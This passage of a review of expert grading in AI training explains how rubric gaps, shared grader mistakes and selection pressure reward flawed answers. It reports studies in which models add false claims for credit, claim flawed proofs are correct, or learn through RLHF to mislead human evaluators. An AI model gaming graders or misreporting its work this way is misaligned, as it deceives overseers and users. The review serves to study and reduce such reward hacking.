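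The medical result is also uncertain because most settings had a single training run. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Yang, Guo and colleagues report an average late in training of 26.2 per cent with dropout and 23.2 per cent without. A second run with dropout scored 23.1 per cent, so the gain disappeared. Chance differences between runs may therefore be larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's 2-point gain in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

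Dropout is less effective when a rubric states the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). A second version of the method, grouped dropout, drops criteria with similar wording together, which raises this to 50 per cent. It beat ordinary dropout in both fields at all three model sizes. However, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, that comparison used the weaker of two ordinary runs (25.9 per cent for grouped dropout against 23.1 for ordinary). In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher (26.2 against 25.1).

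Dropout addresses only part of the problem. Even with half the criteria dropped, the training grader wrongly credited 37.2 per cent of the criteria on HealthBench-Hard late in training, compared with 40.4 per cent without dropout. Dropout also adds no criteria, so it can't penalise an error that the full rubric misses.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A method called RubricArmor looks for criteria missing from a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about the capital of France. A model-written rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

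RubricArmor deliberately searches for answers that meet every criterion in a rubric but have a serious defect. One model writes such an answer, a grader confirms that it gets the full score, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then adds or sharpens a criterion, and the change is kept only if the answer now loses points and a reviewer approves. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

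On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the revised rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, the figure fell to 71.7 per cent. Writing actual bad answers therefore seems to matter more than asking a model to criticise its own rubric. The rubrics gained few criteria (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

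The researchers then trained three small models with these rubrics and compared the results with those from four other ways of writing rubrics. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjusted for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they didn't track false claims during training or compare the training grader with a stronger one.

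They also trained on general chat questions rather than medical ones. Medical questions would be harder for the method because the judge has to recognise the defect. Almost any model knows that Paris isn't in Asia, but a wrong dose is more difficult to spot, and GPT-4.1 missed most of them when the criteria didn't state the correct amount. If the judge doesn't know the correct dose, it will reject the attack as harmless and leave the rubric unchanged. A physician or a reliable drug reference could check the doses instead, at least for the drugs and doses most likely to hurt someone.

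## How grading mistakes pass into a reward model

Developers can train a reward model on past grades to predict how good a new answer is, instead of having a model grader apply a rubric during training. Training needs far more scores than experts can supply, so the reward model scores answers in their place. Random mistakes in the experts' grades mostly average out, but the reward model learns any mistake that all the experts make, because it looks the same in the data as a correct judgment.

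### Fitting a reward to grades or choices

If experts give scores, developers can train the reward model to predict those scores directly. If experts choose between two answers, developers usually use the same Bradley–Terry model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the attorneys' choices, with a reward r, computed from the text of each answer, in place of a fixed strength for each level:

probability that graders choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

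During fitting, developers adjust the model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they reduce:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the answer that graders chose)

If both answers have the same reward, the predicted probability that a grader prefers the chosen answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Raising the chosen answer's reward by 1.1 increases the probability to 0.75 and cuts the loss to 0.29. If graders choose A over B in 75 per cent of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's.

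The gap therefore depends on how one-sided the graders' choices are, regardless of how much the difference between the answers matters. If 75 per cent of graders choose against an answer, the gap is the same whether their reason is a fatal dose or a clumsy paragraph.

### Random mistakes shrink the gap but keep the order

Suppose graders prefer A with probability p, and chance flips a share e of their choices, for example through misclicks. A is then recorded as the winner either when graders prefer it and no flip occurs, or when they prefer B and a flip does occur:

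recorded preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 80 per cent, the results are:

| Share of choices flipped | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. The main drawback is that a weaker signal needs more data. The distance from 50 per cent is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so detecting the preference takes roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. With 30 per cent flipped, that is about six times as many.

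Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this effect by training two small reward models on a public set of people's choices between chatbot answers, with some of the labels deliberately swapped. With 10 per cent swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by just 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving at 16 per cent swapped for one model and 33 per cent for the other. The formula implies that it halves at 25 per cent for a close pair.

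The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to have its labels swapped. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, both models lost nearly all of the signal. Swapping the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Real graders probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so the formula may underestimate how much signal their mistakes remove.

Asking graders to explain their choices may not reveal grading mistakes. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons. The participants noticed only 9 per cent of the substitutions. They were recruited online and were judging unfamiliar text, so experts in their own field might notice more.

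### When graders share a mistake

If answers with a certain flaw look more thorough, and every grader overlooks the flaw and chooses them, the graders make the same choices they would make if those answers really were better. No fitting method can distinguish the two cases from the choices alone, and collecting more choices only reinforces the reward model's error. Correcting it requires information from outside the grades, such as the text of a cited case or a planted error.

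When only some graders notice a flaw, the reward also depends on which answer the others prefer. Suppose 30 per cent notice the flaw and choose the sound answer. If the other 70 per cent have no preference, half of them also choose the sound answer, and it wins with 65 per cent of the choices. But if they favour the flawed answer three times out of four, perhaps because it is longer, the sound answer gets only 47.5 per cent and the flawed one earns the higher reward. This is plausible, since attorneys and law professors tended to prefer longer answers, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

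A shared mistake can also make a harmful habit profitable. In this invented example, an extra claim earns an answer 0.05 in credit but has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A false claim has a true cost of 1, and graders never notice it:

- change in reward from adding the claim = +0.05
- change in true value = 0.05 − 0.10 × 1 = −0.05

Adding the claim raises the reward but makes the answer worse. After 20 such claims, two of them false on average, the reward has risen by 1 and the true value has fallen by 1. If graders deducted the full harm of each false claim they caught, they would have to catch more than half to remove the incentive. The rubric-training experiment fits this pattern, since its longer answers each contained about one more wrong claim, but the values for credit and harm used here are made up.

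### How selection makes a rare flaw common

A reward model can also affect answers without any further training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose 2 per cent of answers contain a flaw that graders overlook, and that the reward model has learned to score these answers above all others. The selected answer is sound only if all n answers are sound:

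probability that the selected answer has the flaw = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

This calculation assumes that each answer has the flaw independently of the others. If the flaw were unrelated to the reward, the selected answer would have it only 2 per cent of the time, even if graders overlooked it. Selection makes a flaw more common only when the flaw, or something that tends to accompany it, raises the reward. To detect this, a developer would do better to have experts check the selected answers, because a random sample of 100 unselected ones would contain only about two with the flaw.

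Selection by an imperfect grader can still help a great deal. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. This raised the share of proofs that human graders judged correct from 26 to 47 per cent. Most of the faults in the proofs evidently did not make o4-mini more likely to choose them.

Wu found that when half of the training labels had been swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking one at random, even though the model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from. Wu judged quality with another reward model trained on the original labels, so the test couldn't show the effect of mistakes already in those labels.

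### Model graders that are wrong in the same places

Whether more graders would help depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two kinds of grader on nine sets of human-graded material, including essays, chatbot dialogues and some HealthBench answers. Three of the graders were ordinary language models, which could reason before giving a verdict. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which returned only a probability for each permitted grade. Because the two kinds work so differently, they might be expected to make different mistakes.

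Across 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0 per cent of cases, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive language models repeated Jev's errors nearly as often, and combining the graders' verdicts was never reliably more accurate than using the best grader alone.

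Some of these errors may have been defensible. On material that several people had graded, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items those people had disagreed about. The models also read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the human graders had each benchmark's own instructions. But even a defensible disagreement with the human label would make a panel of such models look more independent than it is.

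Other studies convert shared errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between graders' errors)

Here k is the number of graders, and the correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of chatbot answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used product information from online shops.

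| Graders | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of graders would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1 ÷ 0.39). Kohli found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

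A group of models can have few effective votes and still be accurate. The three leading models tested by Hossain and colleagues had the fewest effective votes but were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, far more often than the small models. Their few errors coincided 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one can therefore help more than adding several weak ones, but a second strong grader is a poor check on the first.

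Results differ on whether a panel grades better than a single model. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the full panel on every dataset, whereas in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every individual grader. Models from the same family shared more errors in *SynthAVE* (a correlation of 0.53) than models from different families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's tests, more elaborate voting rules closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent graders, even when the rules could use the correct answers.

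Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that graders share. In medicine or law, these examples could be answers with planted errors. Ordinary expert labels would not be enough if the experts had missed the same errors.

All these measurements concern model graders. Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but they were measured against the majority human judgment, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. No one has measured how often physicians or attorneys overlook the same error.

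### Reward models trained on experts' proof grades

Mathematics offers the clearest example of expert grades turned into a reward model. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to reproduce these scores:

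reward for the verifier = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The rubric also required a proof of any result taken from a paper. This should prevent a model from using a citation to cover a gap in its proof, as some models did in First Proof.

The formula rewards the verifier's score and ignores the reasons for it. If an expert gives a flawed proof 0, a verifier that also gives 0 gets the full reward, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second checker on those grades to assess whether each reported fault is real and justifies the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this checker's mark. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but those figures came from the second checker itself. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

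This check protects against invented faults but does little about missed ones. If an expert overlooks a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a verifier that finds the flaw and gives 0 gets no reward. Training on such a label discourages the verifier from reporting the flaw. This follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't measure how often it happened.

The same problem affects the model that writes the proofs. It also scores its own work, and 76 per cent of its reward depends on the proof's score and 24 per cent on the accuracy of its self-assessment. If the verifier catches a fatal flaw, the model earns up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for denying it, so the reward favours honesty. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof full marks, the model can earn 1.0 by claiming the proof is correct, but only 0.76 by admitting the flaw.

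Shao and colleagues reduce missed errors by checking each new proof many times. Their automatic labelling gives the proof the lowest score from any check, provided that enough checks give that score and the second checker confirms their criticisms. A fault can therefore lower the label even if most checks miss it. If no check finds a confirmed fault, the proof gets full marks, so a fault that every check misses passes into the next round of training. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds. The researchers say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't report a figure.

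With many attempts and checks per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded both results. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 school-competition problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

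Dekoninck and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge proofs, using the pass-or-fail labels for 1,733 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. On 292 other proofs, its agreement with the human labels rose from 70.7 to 83.8 per cent, and a majority vote over five attempts raised it to 88.1 per cent. On undergraduate problems, which were almost absent from its training, agreement rose only from 72.1 to 75.0 per cent. Much of what it learned may therefore be specific to school competitions.

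These figures measure agreement with the experts who graded the proofs. If about 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, as the researchers estimate, a judge that made no mistakes would score about 95 per cent, and one that had learned to repeat the experts' mistakes could score higher.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Training on a reward that reflects human weaknesses could also make the resulting errors harder for people to spot. The best-known experiment on this is from 2024. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward meant to imitate human approval. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a long story, or 10 minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers hardly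 changed. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained saw extracts so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from them. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

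When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that evaluators would no longer be misled. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is best read as an extreme case of a shared mistake, because the reward model lacked the information needed to recognise a wrong answer.

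*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original experiment. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48 per cent, to over 80 per cent. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10 per cent and unverified claims by about 4 per cent. None of these studies used physicians, lawyers or mathematicians as evaluators, so applying their results to expert grading is an inference.

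### Keeping the minority's votes

When several graders judge the same pair of answers, developers can keep every vote or reduce them to one majority label. Suppose seven of ten physicians prefer answer A and three prefer B because they noticed a wrong dose in A. With all ten votes, the reward model fits best when it scores A above B by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With only the label "A wins", the vote looks unanimous, and training keeps widening the gap. Keeping every vote also preserves correct objections that a majority label would discard.

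However, answer A still gets the higher reward, so best-of-n selection would choose it over B. Keeping the split votes records the physicians' disagreement but does not correct the mistake. If all ten physicians miss the dosing error, their votes will show no disagreement.

Some minority votes are also noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently people label harmful content. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. However, an inconsistent annotator may still be right about a particular answer.

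When a vote is split, it may be better to find out why the graders disagreed. DeepSeek's second checker does something similar when it tests a reported fault instead of counting how many checks found it. In the example with ten physicians, someone could look up the dose and, if it is wrong, label B the winner. This takes more work than a vote, but the developer could reserve it for objections that would matter to a patient or client.

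Developers also have to decide whether to train on choices or on rubric scores. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either, but a reward model fitted to their attorneys' choices would probably reward longer answers, while one fitted to the rubric scores would learn little about depth or judgment. To find out which leads to more false statements, developers could train one model on each and have attorneys check both models' answers against the source documents.
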